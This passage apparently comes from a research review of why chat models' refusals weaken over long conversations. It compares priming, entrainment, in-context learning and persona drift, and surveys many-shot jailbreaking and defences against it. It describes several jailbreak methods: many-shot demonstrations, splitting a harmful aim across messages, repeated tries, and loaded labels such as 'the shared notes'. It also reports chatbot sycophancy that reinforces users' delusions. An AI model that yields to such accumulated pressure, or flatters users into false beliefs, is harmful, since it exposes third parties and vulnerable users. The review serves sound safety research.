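The left side is the log posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses after the conversation. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which compare them before it. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an exchange would be from an answering assistant than from a refusing one. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, write the same sum for a "harmful mode" and a "safe mode" of a model. In their version, examples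 of harmful compliance raise the total and harmless exchanges lower it.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose that safety training leaves prior odds of 1 to 99 in favour of A, and that each concession in the transcript is three times as probable from an answering assistant as from a refusing one. Each concession then multiplies the odds by 3, which adds about 1.1 to a log that starts at −4.6. If an answering assistant always complies and a refusing one never does, the chance of compliance rises as follows:

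| Concessions so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of compliance | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% |

An exchange about the weather is equally probable from either assistant, so its ratio is 1 and it leaves the total unchanged. A refusal has a ratio below 1 and lowers the total.

The evidence in this example grows in equal steps, but the probability of compliance barely changes at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. If a model's refusals drop sharply at turn 15, there may therefore have been nothing unusual about that turn.

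Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, observed this S-shaped curve in real models. They also allowed for the fact that each further example counts for less than the one before:

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, N the number of examples, γ the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly additional examples lose their force. The two hypotheses are equally probable at the crossover point

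N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented numbers above and α = 0, N* is about 4.2, so compliance becomes more likely than not at the fifth concession. If α is 0.5, N* is about 17.5, and that point comes at the eighteenth. Small differences in how evidence accumulates can determine whether a model complies early in a conversation or very late.

The formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.98 with the results on data that Bigelow and colleagues had held back. But their main tests used yes-or-no questions about personality traits, and every example pointed the same way. An ordinary chat rarely provides such uniform evidence. Most of Maya's twenty turns, for example, are about planning a meeting, and one is a refusal.

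The Bayesian account also suggests why safety training might give way under enough contrary evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but the model could still pick up that behaviour from examples. In the formula, training makes b more negative and leaves γ largely unchanged, so the crossover point moves further away but does not disappear. Arora and colleagues report that formulas with no Bayesian basis fit the data equally well, so they do not claim to have proved that language models perform Bayesian inference.

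### Why priming and in-context learning overlap

In people, learning outlasts brief activation, but in a chat model the effects of both would disappear with the transcript.

The explanations also overlap because in-context learning can be defined broadly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, so any priming that helps the model predict what comes next counts as in-context learning. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) describe structural priming as a simple form of in-context learning, in which one sentence serves as the demonstration and the task is to produce another with the same structure. Earlier studies that they review found that priming in models accumulates over several sentences, much as evidence does in the formula,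 but also that recent sentences have more influence, which a plain sum of evidence does not predict.

Induction heads could produce both priming and in-context learning. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that, when the current token has appeared before, finds the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. If the transcript contains "shared notes" and the model has just written "shared", an induction head will make "notes" more likely. That looks like priming, but *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism as particularly important for in-context learning.

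Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some heads copy meaning, in addition to the heads that copy exact tokens. These concept induction heads carry whole words forward and help with translation and synonyms. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had it copy a sentence, the model produced a paraphrase. So an effect that survives a change of wording could still come from a kind of copying.

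Zhou and colleagues matched the two main theories of human priming, brief activation and error-driven learning, to parts of in-context learning. They recorded a model's internal state while it processed sentences with a certain structure, then added that record, called a steering vector, to the model's state as it processed a new sentence without any earlier text. The model favoured the structure again, as in ordinary priming. But vectors from less expected sentences did not have a stronger effect, although less expected sentences do when a model reads them directly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the steering vector captures something like brief activation, while error-driven learning may require a temporary change in how the model computes. If they are right, both theories describe parts of in-context learning rather than alternatives to it.

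Researchers can still disagree about what a model picks up from a transcript. It might be surface form, meaning words, sentence patterns and the habit of opening with "Sure". Or it might be a policy about which requests to answer. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, turned this disagreement into hypotheses. Let N_b be the number of earlier examples in which an assistant answers a harmless request, and N_h the number in which it answers a harmful one. Both show an assistant complying. If models learn only "the assistant complies", then

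P(comply) = f(N_b + N_h)

and the two kinds of example are interchangeable. If harmless examples teach a model nothing new, because it would answer those requests anyway, then P(comply) = f(N_h). A third possibility is that both kinds matter but in different ways.

Dai and Patel rejected the first hypothesis for all four models they tested, which is evidence against the explanation that models simply get into a habit of saying yes. They also found that harmless examples reduced harmful compliance in two models, slightly increased it in a third and had no clear effect in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that harmless exchanges always favour safe behaviour is therefore too simple.

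### Explanations that need neither

A model might stay consistent with its own earlier replies. One small concession would then make a similar one more likely, and a series of them could weaken its refusals. The closest evidence comes from experiments on mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the experimenters inserted more earlier errors. Larger models were no less affected.

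Recognising a mistake does not always stop it from affecting a model's later answers. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes models that received a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Some did much worse than they would have without the draft, even after correctly judging it to be wrong. Similarly, a model might recognise that an earlier concession was a mistake and still be more likely to make another, though the arithmetic results alone don't establish this.

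Other results suggest that consistency with oneself is only part of the explanation. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), models often repeated wrong answers from the conversation, including ones the user had suggested, and became more susceptible to this as the mistakes accumulated. The consistency explanation also overlaps with in-context learning, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers as a possible cause of its results. The consistency explanation differs mainly in claiming that only the assistant's replies have an effect.

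The persona drift explanation holds that refusing certain requests is part of the character developers train a model to adopt. If a conversation moves the model away from that character, its refusals may weaken along with its other traits, even if nobody has mentioned anything harmful. Researchers have looked for such movement in models' internal activations. This explanation, too, can overlap with in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues used personas as the hypotheses in their Bayesian formula, so persona drift might be how accumulated evidence appears inside the model.

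A user can get a harmful answer without any weakening of the model's refusals, either by trying repeatedly or by spreading a harmful aim over several messages. With enough tries, a model that refuses 90% of the time will probably answer at least once, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) cautions that one multi-turn method may outscore another only because it has a larger search budget. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that messages that look benign individually can succeed together as a jailbreak, in which case the model may never have received a request it would have refused at the start. Experimenters can exclude both possibilities by making the same request once in a fresh chat and once after a long one.

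### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the prediction of each remaining explanation if it alone were responsible for the weakening.

| | Entrainment | Priming | In-context learning | Consistency with own replies | Persona drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it matter who said the words?** | Yes, the assistant must adopt the user's terms | No | Yes, the assistant's conduct is the main evidence | Yes, only the assistant's replies count | Not necessarily |
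| **Does friendly, harmless talk suffice?** | No, unless it reframes the request | Perhaps slightly, if it repeats the forms of answering | Only if the model infers a general policy of complying | No, there must be an earlier concession | Yes, if it moves the model out of character |
| **Does paraphrase remove the effect?** | Only if the new words lose the framing | Mostly | No | No | No |
| **Does it fade with distance?** | Not while the terms stay in use | Yes | Not in the plain formula | Only slightly | Only if later talk restores the character |
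| **Can wording be copied without compliance?** | Yes, if the framing does not follow | Yes, but the two should usually rise together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fading with distance is one of the less useful rows because both priming and in-context learning can explain it. Dai and Patel found that examples of harmful compliance had more effect when they came just before the final request. Priming could produce this pattern, but in-context learning could too, if the model gives recent evidence more weight.

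The last row is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B often copied the fixed opening words of its examples even when it went on to refuse, while Gemma-4-31B dropped the opening almost entirely when it refused. Dai and Patel conclude that copying a format and complying are independent in Llama, but that a refusal overrides the format of the examples in Gemma.

An experimenter could use Maya's conversation to test the row on who said the words. The experimenter would prepare three copies, each containing "the shared notes" ten times. In the first, Maya and the assistant both use the phrase. In the second, only Maya uses it, and the assistant says "the file". In the third, both say "the file", and the phrase appears only in a calendar entry that the assistant opens. Each copy ends with the same request for a summary of Tom's private messages.

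Priming predicts about equal compliance in all three copies. Entrainment predicts the most compliance where the assistant has adopted the phrase. In-context learning predicts little difference, provided that every copy includes the assistant's advice at turn 13 that everyone should read the file.

The paraphrase test in the table requires two edits to the original conversation. One replaces "the shared notes" with "the team's file" throughout, which changes the words but keeps the framing. Refusals should then mostly recover if priming weakened them, but stay weak if entrainment or in-context learning did.

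The second edit uses the neutral label "the March file" and deletes the remark that the file belongs to the team, but keeps the advice that everyone should read it. This removes the framing, so entrainment predicts that refusals will recover. In-context learning predicts that they will stay weak, because the assistant has still recommended that Tom's colleagues read his private messages. Consistency with the assistant's own earlier replies predicts the same, so this edit can't distinguish between those two explanations.

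## Measurements of language models matching earlier wording

Entrainment can weaken a model's refusals only if the model adopts the user's wording. Models do match earlier wording, often more closely than a person would. It is harder to tell whether they are responding to a conversation partner, to the topic, or just to words already in the transcript.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

Kandra and colleagues tested whether a language model adapts to its partner over a whole conversation, as they had found people do on the telephone. They gave 17 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) different writing styles and had every pair discuss what makes a good day. Twelve of the 136 conversations got stuck in repeating patterns, which left 124 to analyse.

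They ran the same test as on the telephone calls, checking whether the grammatical rules in a speaker's later turns had appeared in the partner's earlier turns more often than in an unrelated conversation. For a rule of average frequency, the odds ratio was about 1.22 (the exponential of 0.198), close to the 1.26 they found for people. All the conversations had the same topic, so subject matter is a less likely explanation for the matching than it was for the telephone calls.

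The researchers then had one pair of copies hold the conversation 520 times and compared the two copies' grammar in successive stretches of 200 words. Their grammar grew more similar throughout the conversation, and fastest near the start. The copies could also have grown more similar without influencing each other, if both gradually lost their assigned styles and went back to writing like ordinary GPT-4o. The comparison with unrelated conversations addresses this possibility, because a copy that had returned to its default style would resemble speakers in other conversations as much as its partner.

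Kandra and colleagues call the process "adaptation". They avoid "priming" and "alignment" because both words suggest human mental processes, and their data only show that the grammar became more similar.

### A model in place of a human speaker

A conversation between two models can't show how a person would have replied, so Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took existing dialogues and replaced one of the two speakers with a model from the sixth turn onwards. They used everyday dialogues from material for English learners, film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR. They used the original speaker's reply to measure how closely a person had matched the previous turn at the same point, and a random utterance from the same collection to estimate how much matching to expect by chance.

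The study covered eight model sizes from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to respond as an assistant. Testing these 16 models on three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model matched the previous turn significantly more than the random utterance or the human reply did.

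| Feature | More than a random utterance | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the turn | 81% | 63% |
| Proper nouns repeated | 100% | 35% |
| Words repeated | 85% | 79% |

A model can score high without copying anything. Blevins and colleagues also compared the use of function words, including quantifiers such as "some" and "many". Only 27% of the human turns contained a quantifier. The largest pretrained Llama model used few quantifiers whether or not the previous turn had one, so it probably matched many turns by leaving them out.

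Instruction-tuned models generally matched the previous turn less than pretrained ones did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that assistant training encourages models to add new information. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated more than people did. This may matter for refusals, because a label such as Maya's "the shared notes" works much like a name.

They also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. On most features, the reply resembled the turns of the speaker whose part the model had taken over more than it resembled the other speaker's. Human replies showed the same pattern. So the models did not treat all earlier text alike, as they would if repetition were the only influence. However, some of the similarity may come from the situation. For example, a customer's turns resemble each other because customers mostly ask for things.

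Blevins and colleagues doubt that models match their partners for the same reasons people do. They think the likelier cause is pretraining on complete documents, many of which have a single author and a consistent style. A model that has learned to predict such documents will tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. On this explanation, models could match a partner without being aware of one, and matching should appear in pretrained models, which is where most of it was found.

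### More overlap but less reuse

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used the replies that Blevins and colleagues had published to study sentence structure. The analysis covers 707 everyday dialogues and the same sixteen models. It counts grammatical rules, each of which describes how one part of a sentence divides into smaller parts. "The reader reviewed the paper", for example, uses these three:

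S → NP VP,  NP → DT NN,  VP → VBD NP

The first rule divides the sentence (S) into a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP). The second divides a noun phrase into a determiner and a noun, and the third divides the verb phrase into a past-tense verb and another noun phrase. Eberstadt excluded rules that occurred only once in the human dialogues and rules that did not divide anything, which left 1,405.

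The dialogues contained 1,901 model replies to human turns that used at least one of these rules. For each, Eberstadt counted how many of the human turn's rules recurred in the model's reply and how many recurred in the original human reply. As a baseline, Eberstadt also compared the model's reply with a human turn from an unrelated dialogue.

All sixteen models reused more rules from the turn they were answering than from the unrelated turn, with odds of reuse 2.0 to 4.3 times as high. All eight instruction-tuned models also reused more rules than the human speaker had, with odds 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. The pretrained models were closer to the human level, and four of the eight did not differ significantly from it.

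Eberstadt found that instruction-tuned models reused more of the previous turn's grammar rules than their pretrained counterparts, with an odds ratio of 1.56. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, reused 15.9% of the rules before instruction tuning and 20.8% after it. But when Eberstadt held constant the number of different rules in the reply, the instruction-tuned models reused less, with an odds ratio of 0.60. The first result may therefore not mean that training a model as an assistant makes it copy the user's grammar more.

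Both results can be true because instruction-tuned models write replies with more grammatical structure. In an invented example, a user's message contains 20 different rules. A pretrained model writes a short reply with 6 rules, 3 of which also occur in the message. An instruction-tuned model writes a fuller reply with 12 rules, 4 of which do. The instruction-tuned model reuses more of the message's rules (20% against 15%), but a smaller share of its own rules match the message (a third against half).

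The comparison with unrelated turns supports this explanation. Neither kind of model received those turns as input, yet the odds of overlap with them were about 2.1 times as high for instruction-tuned models as for pretrained ones. Replacing the unrelated turn with the real one multiplied the odds of overlap by about 3.2 for pretrained models and only 2.4 for instruction-tuned ones.

The figure of 1.56 better describes what an assistant produces, because users see the total overlap in its replies. The figure of 0.60 is more useful for deciding whether assistant training strengthens a tendency to copy, and it suggests that training does not. Eberstadt presents 0.60 as a description, not a causal estimate, because the amount of structure in a reply also comes from the model. With structure held constant, the pretrained models reused clearly more wording than people did (odds ratios of 2.0 to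 2.5), while three of the instruction-tuned Gemma models were about level with people.

Shared topic could still explain part of the effect, because the unrelated turn came from a different conversation, usually about something else. If someone asks which shelf the medicine is on, the answer will probably contain a phrase such as "on the second shelf", whether or not the speaker tends to copy grammar. Comparing the model with the human speaker helps, because both were answering the same question. But all sixteen models' replies were closer to the previous turn in vocabulary and meaning than the human replies were, so some of the extra grammatical overlap could be a by-product of staying closer to the topic.

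### Real chats and a naming game

All of these models joined dialogues that people had written for other people. The evidence from conversations between real users and chatbots is less clear. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, analysed 7,850 English and 234 German chats. They measured the complexity of each side's sentences, using features such as the depth of nesting and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then divided each chat into eight phases and checked whether the gap in complexity between user and chatbot narrowed more often than it did after they shuffled the turns.

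The chats with language models did not converge on any of the four measures. On the combined score for sentence complexity, the gap between user and model narrowed in 41% of the English chats and 47% of the shuffled versions. Human conversations converged clearly in two of five collections, one of which consisted of people explaining a board game. In the other three, convergence was weak or absent.

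Wang and colleagues did find that users and chatbots grew more similar when they compared all four measures together. That comparison also counts links between different features, such as one side's depth of nesting and the other side's distance between linked words, so it is unclear what the two sides were matching. The researchers also combined chats with many different models, which could hide convergence by some of them.

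These findings don't contradict Eberstadt's, because a chatbot can reuse the rules in a short question and still give a long, intricate answer. But the findings do make it risky to assume that a model that matches the last turn will match its user more and more as a chat goes on.

The tangram game used by Jones and colleagues is closer to the example of Maya's label, since the players have to agree on what to call the figures. The researchers paired GPT-5 with people and with a copy of itself. The pairs made up of two copies of GPT-5 chose the right figure only 56% of the time in the first ten rounds, but reached 86% in the next ten and 99% by the fourth set of ten. By the end, their word overlap was about twice that of human pairs.

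The copies did not develop short names, though. Their descriptions averaged 58 words at the start and 56 at the end, while human pairs shortened theirs to a few words. People mostly said what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, whereas GPT-5 tended to describe its triangles and angles.

Pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst, still using about 30 words and getting about 70% of the figures right by the final ten rounds. One reason may be that when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to keep a description that had worked than one that had failed. When its partner was a copy of itself, it kept successful descriptions more often than failed ones.

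Differences in length could partly explain the low word overlap in mixed pairs, because a six-word description can share at most six words with a fifty-word one. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore told GPT-5 to use short, picture-like descriptions and to shorten them as the game went on. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as human pairs, and 59% of GPT-5's partners thought it was human. Accuracy and word overlap were still lower than in human pairs.

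A model can therefore settle on stable names using only the transcript. The GPT-5 pairs had low accuracy in the first rounds, which suggests that they worked out their names during the game. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need a similar way of seeing the figures, which two copies of one model have automatically. However, in *LVLMs and humans ground differently in referential communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues used a similar game in which one partner gave all the descriptions, and pairs of models became less accurate over time.

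The GPT-5 pairs formed conventions, but it is too early to call them conceptual pacts, which are specific to a partner. Jones and colleagues kept each pair together throughout a game, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 would drop an agreed name when someone new joined. The results also count against the idea that models automatically adopt whatever a person calls something. Maya's assistant has an easier task, however, because it can open the file and there is no doubt about which one she means.

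### Priming with the topic removed

In a priming experiment, researchers can keep topic out of the comparison by changing only the structure of the earlier sentence. Jumelet and colleagues did this in 2024 with the same two structures as in the experiments on people, one with "to" and one without. They measured the priming effect as

PE(X) = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

where T_X is a target sentence with structure X, P_X is an earlier sentence with the same structure, and P_Y is an earlier sentence with the other structure. The effect is positive if the matching sentence makes the target more probable.

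Researchers tested GPT-2 and several models with about seven billion parameters, all now old, for structural priming, the tendency to favor the grammatical structure of a preceding sentence. When the two sentences had no words in common, only 26% to 38% of the items showed priming for both of the structures being compared. In the rest, one structure benefited at the other's expense or neither did. Priming was more balanced when the researchers scored only the part of the sentence where the two structures differ, and it was also stronger when the sentences shared words.

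Some of the most influential shared words were "the" and "to". In people, repeating such function words adds little or nothing to structural priming. Models apparently rely more than people do on exact words and less on abstract structure, at least for this kind of sentence. This is one reason to expect paraphrase to weaken priming in a model.

Like people, the models showed an inverse frequency effect. Earlier sentences that were less predictable to a model had more influence on the next one. For example, when a verb that usually takes the "to" form appeared in the other form, it primed that other form more strongly. Eberstadt found a similar pattern in dialogue. In all sixteen models, the extra reuse of grammar rules from the previous turn was larger for rarer rules.

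Error-driven learning, the usual explanation for the effect in people, can't apply directly to a model with fixed weights. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the effect from human writing. Eberstadt adds that rare rules may be tied to particular words or topics, which would also make them recur within a conversation. The effect doesn't show whether priming or in-context learning better describes what models do, because the Bayesian account also gives an event more weight if one of the hypotheses makes it very unlikely.

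### Repetition without a partner

*Llama See, Llama Do* tests GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, one of them instruction-tuned, without a conversation. The researchers asked the models simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, after showing them a related statement (bananas are white inside), an unrelated one (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word such as "Promotion".

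In every model, the word from the earlier text became more probable, typically by a factor of 10 to 100, whether or not it was random. The words started with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so even a hundredfold increase can leave a word with only a 1 in 100 chance.

The size of the increase depended on meaning, so the effect isn't simply copying words. A false statement such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" in a later answer about Greece more than a true one such as "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". The earlier word does not have to be relevant, and the token before it does not have to be repeated, as it does for copying by an induction head.

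The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and trained the switches to reduce the effect while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough. With all heads on, a misleading statement moved the distracting word from an average rank of about 1,757th among the possible next tokens to about 37th. With the 36 heads off, the same statement moved it only from about 1,707th to about 1,290th.

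With those heads turned off, the model largely kept its ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and its accuracy on few-example spelling correction and translation tasks fell by no more than three percentage points. So although priming and in-context learning overlap in theory, it seems possible to weaken one kind of repetition while leaving much of a model's in-context learning intact. In principle, a researcher could do this during a long chat and see whether refusals recover. This would be difficult in practice because the relevant heads varied with the kind of fact, numbering between 30 and 110, and no one has found the set involved in calling private messages "the shared notes".

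The researchers use "contextual entrainment" to describe a pattern in a model's output, and they say the term implies no connection with human entrainment.

### From repeated sentences to opinions

A single token is a small thing to repeat, and the entrainment explanation requires a change in how the model treats a request. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, took a step in that direction by studying whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. They measured the average change in log probability per token:

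E = (1/n) Σ_i [log P(c_i | c, q, c_1…c_{i−1}) − log P(c_i | q, c_1…c_{i−1})]

Here c is a sentence of n tokens that comes before a question q, and c_i is its i-th token. The formula compares the probability the model assigns to c as an answer with and without c earlier in its context. Across six models answering factual questions, the average was 2.02, which means that having c in the context made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as probable (e^2.02).

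A model that has begun to repeat a sentence can easily finish it, so the answers that the models wrote freely are more informative. Without an earlier statement, the six models answered 74% of the factual questions correctly. This fell to 56% after a true statement about something else, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, and to 47% after a false statement about the subject itself, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

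Instruction tuning reduced the drop. The three instruction-tuned models fell from about 80% to 76% after the true statement and to 63% after the false one. The larger drop after the false statement may be closer to sycophancy than to repetition, because an assistant may treat "Tokyo is part of France" as information from the user and defer to it.

For opinions, Liu and Chu used 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's social and political views. Before each question, they placed an opinion on a different question. For instance, a statement about wanting neighbours with the same language and customs might come before a question about the importance of family. They classified each answer as supportive or opposed, and checked whether it matched the model's answer when it had read no opinion first.

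Originally supportive answers stayed supportive 82% of the time after a supportive statement and 73% after an opposed one. Originally opposed answers stayed opposed 64% of the time after an opposed statement and 55% after a supportive one. In both cases, the earlier statement shifted the answers by about nine percentage points in its own direction. All three instruction-tuned models shifted in the same direction, though by different amounts.

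Earlier text can therefore affect the opinions a model expresses. The models may have picked up a general tendency to support or oppose whatever the question proposed, since the opinion they had read was about something else and they couldn't simply have adopted it. This fits the idea that a model infers a policy from its context better than the idea that a model adopts a phrase's framing when it repeats the phrase.

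The classification is also rough. A program labelled each answer by whether it was closer in meaning to a ready-made supportive statement or an opposed one. When Liu and Chu showed the models their own earlier answers before asking the same question again, opposed answers stayed opposed only 79% of the time on average, and only 53% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Changes on that scale suggest that the labels contain a good deal of error, although a model may sometimes change its position after reading its own answer.

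Another of their measurements separates wording from stance more directly. After a model read an opinion, the opposite opinion on the same question also became more probable, by a factor of roughly 2.2 to 2.7 per token in the largest models. The model reused the topic and vocabulary and became more likely to argue either side, which is evidence against treating shared wording as a sign of agreement.

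As model size increased in the Qwen3 family, earlier text had less effect on a repeated opinion but more effect on related sentences that the model had not read. The effect on a repeated opinion fell from 3.91 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion, or from about 50 times as probable per token to about 28 times. Liu and Chu conclude that small models depend more on repeating tokens, while larger ones make more use of topic and style. Repetition of false factual statements was an exception and rose slightly with size.

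The meaning of earlier wording can influence a model's output even when the model doesn't repeat the words. In *Does liking yellow imply driving a school bus?* (2025), Gonen, Blevins and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sentence about a man who likes yellow and asked it to complete another about his job, and it wrote that he was a school bus driver. If larger models are more open to this kind of influence, a euphemism could affect them even when they never repeat it.

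Measurements of style suggest a weaker relation with model size. Blevins and colleagues found that larger models matched their partners slightly less on most features, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eberstadt found no consistent trend for grammar. The largest model in either study had 70 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the biggest commercial assistants.

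Liu and Chu also found heads that influenced many kinds of factual question, which makes the effect easier to control than it had seemed. Turning off these shared heads, between 2% and 4% of the total, cut the average effect from 2.02 to 1.11. Accuracy after a distracting statement improved in five of the six models, and accuracy without one fell by only 2.3 points on average. The test used factual questions, so it does not show whether the same heads contribute to the nine-point shift in opinions. If turning them off removed the repetition but left that shift unchanged, repeating earlier wording and shifting opinions would have at least partly separate causes inside the model.

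There is little evidence so far that matching earlier wording changes a model's stance. A stronger test would have the model itself use a loaded label several times, then measure its judgement of the thing labelled and compare the result with that for a neutral label. Liu and Chu's experiments are poorly suited to testing this link because the opinion in them came from an unidentified source and concerned a different question.

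### The amplification spiral

The boldest claim that matching leads to agreement is about people's beliefs, not models' refusals. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reviewed research on AI-associated delusions, meaning persistent false beliefs that a person builds up with a chatbot over a sustained exchange. They propose that three features of chatbots may combine in an "amplification spiral": the chatbot matches the user's wording and grammar, produces content that fits the user's personal ideas and history, and endorses those ideas without checking them against reality.

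They call the second feature hyperpersonalized generation, which is closer to a shared framing than to shared wording. According to media reports, one user asked ChatGPT to examine a takeaway receipt for hidden messages, and it said it found references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. The harm came from these claims, which the chatbot could have made in a style quite unlike the user's.

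Researchers have measured wording matching, sycophancy and delusional content separately. Blevins and colleagues found that language models match earlier wording. In the largest analysis of chat logs in the review, which covers 19 users and more than 391,000 messages, over 70% of the chatbot's messages showed sycophancy and over 45% of all messages contained delusional content. These figures come from conversations that involved delusions, so they can't show how common such conversations are. They also don't show that matching made the chatbot more sycophantic or the user more deluded.

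Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis. They write that researchers have yet to study how much matching occurs in these conversations and whether more of it makes delusions more likely. Matching and sycophancy could also occur together without reinforcing each other, if the same training process produced both. Eberstadt notes that people tend to think well of others who seem similar to them, so training on human ratings might reward a model for sounding like the user. The same ratings could also reward it for agreeing with the user.

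The timing of the matching is a further problem for the spiral. In *Who accommodates whom?* (2026), cited by Augustin and colleagues, Chen, Guan and Jeong analysed 1,319 real conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while the users converged gradually. Kandra and colleagues also saw the fastest change near the start, although their copies of GPT-4o kept converging. If a model does most of its matching within a message or two, matching alone doesn't explain well why a belief grows over hundreds of messages, or why refusals keep weakening for fifty turns. Something else would have to accumulate in the transcript, such as a framing that the assistant extends a little each time or a growing record of concessions.

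## Experiments that place examples of compliance in the context

Researchers can test whether a growing record of concessions weakens refusals by writing the record themselves. They prepare a transcript in which an assistant has already answered a number of requests, add a new harmful request at the end, and count how often the model refuses it. They control the number, content and position of the example exchanges, called demonstrations, which isn't possible in an ordinary chat.

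### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed models up to 256 demonstrations of an assistant giving harmful answers. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 were enough to change the answers of every model tested, including GPT-4.

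The change was more gradual than those figures suggest. The researchers also measured the probability of a harmful reply when it was still too small to show up in the replies themselves, and found that it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

E is an average over requests, C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model picks up the behaviour, and K is a floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0, α is 0.5 and the left side equals 8 after four demonstrations. Each fourfold increase in n halves the left side, to 4, 2 and 1. The probability of a harmful reply therefore rises from 0.03% at 4 demonstrations to 1.8% at 16, 14% at 64 and 37% at 256.

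The same kind of curve described how models improved at trivia, logic and common-sense questions as the prompt included more solved examples. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 also tended to have a larger α, so they picked up the harmful behaviour faster, as larger models also tend to do with other tasks. Anil and colleagues took the matching curves as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning.

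This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a power law could appear even if the model were mostly copying. Anil and colleagues also showed mathematically that two simple mechanisms based on induction heads, the components that copy earlier sequences, produce power laws. The Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues clearly outperformed its rivals only at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, and only in small models that they had trained on artificial text.

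Examples of compliance with requests about discrimination alone did not lead Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but examples from a broad mix of topics other than deception did. This makes more sense if the model was inferring what kind of assistant the transcript contained than if it was only repeating recent vocabulary. An assistant that answers many kinds of harmful request will probably answer another kind. However, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for varied topics in examples from public datasets.

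### Attempts to stop it

Anil and colleagues found that both ordinary safety training and training specifically to resist this attack raised C but did not reduce α. In the invented example above, doubling C would mean that an attacker needed four times as many demonstrations to reach the same probability. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the extra training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

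In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B, then flattened it by training the model on about 4,000 examples. After training, 48 demonstrations produced essentially no inappropriate replies. The probability of a harmful reply still rose slowly on one of their four datasets, and they projected that the attack would succeed at about 256 demonstrations, far more than the model's context could hold.

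The length of the training contexts may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on contexts with at most ten demonstrations and tested with up to thirty. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on contexts at least as long as the ones they tested, so their model may have learned to resist the attack only at the lengths it was trained on.

Adding text to the prompt can also help. In one test by Anil and colleagues, written warnings before and after the demonstrations cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, while examples of refusals at the start only cut it to 54%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that placing one refusal at the very end, after the harmful request, substantially reduced attack success, including on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The refusal's position plausibly explains part of this reduction,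 but their careful choice of example may also have contributed.

On current commercial systems, a low success rate may reflect the provider's filters rather than the model's own refusals. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that in follow-up tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, prompts with 256 demonstrations had a success rate of 0% because OpenAI's filters blocked them before the model could reply.

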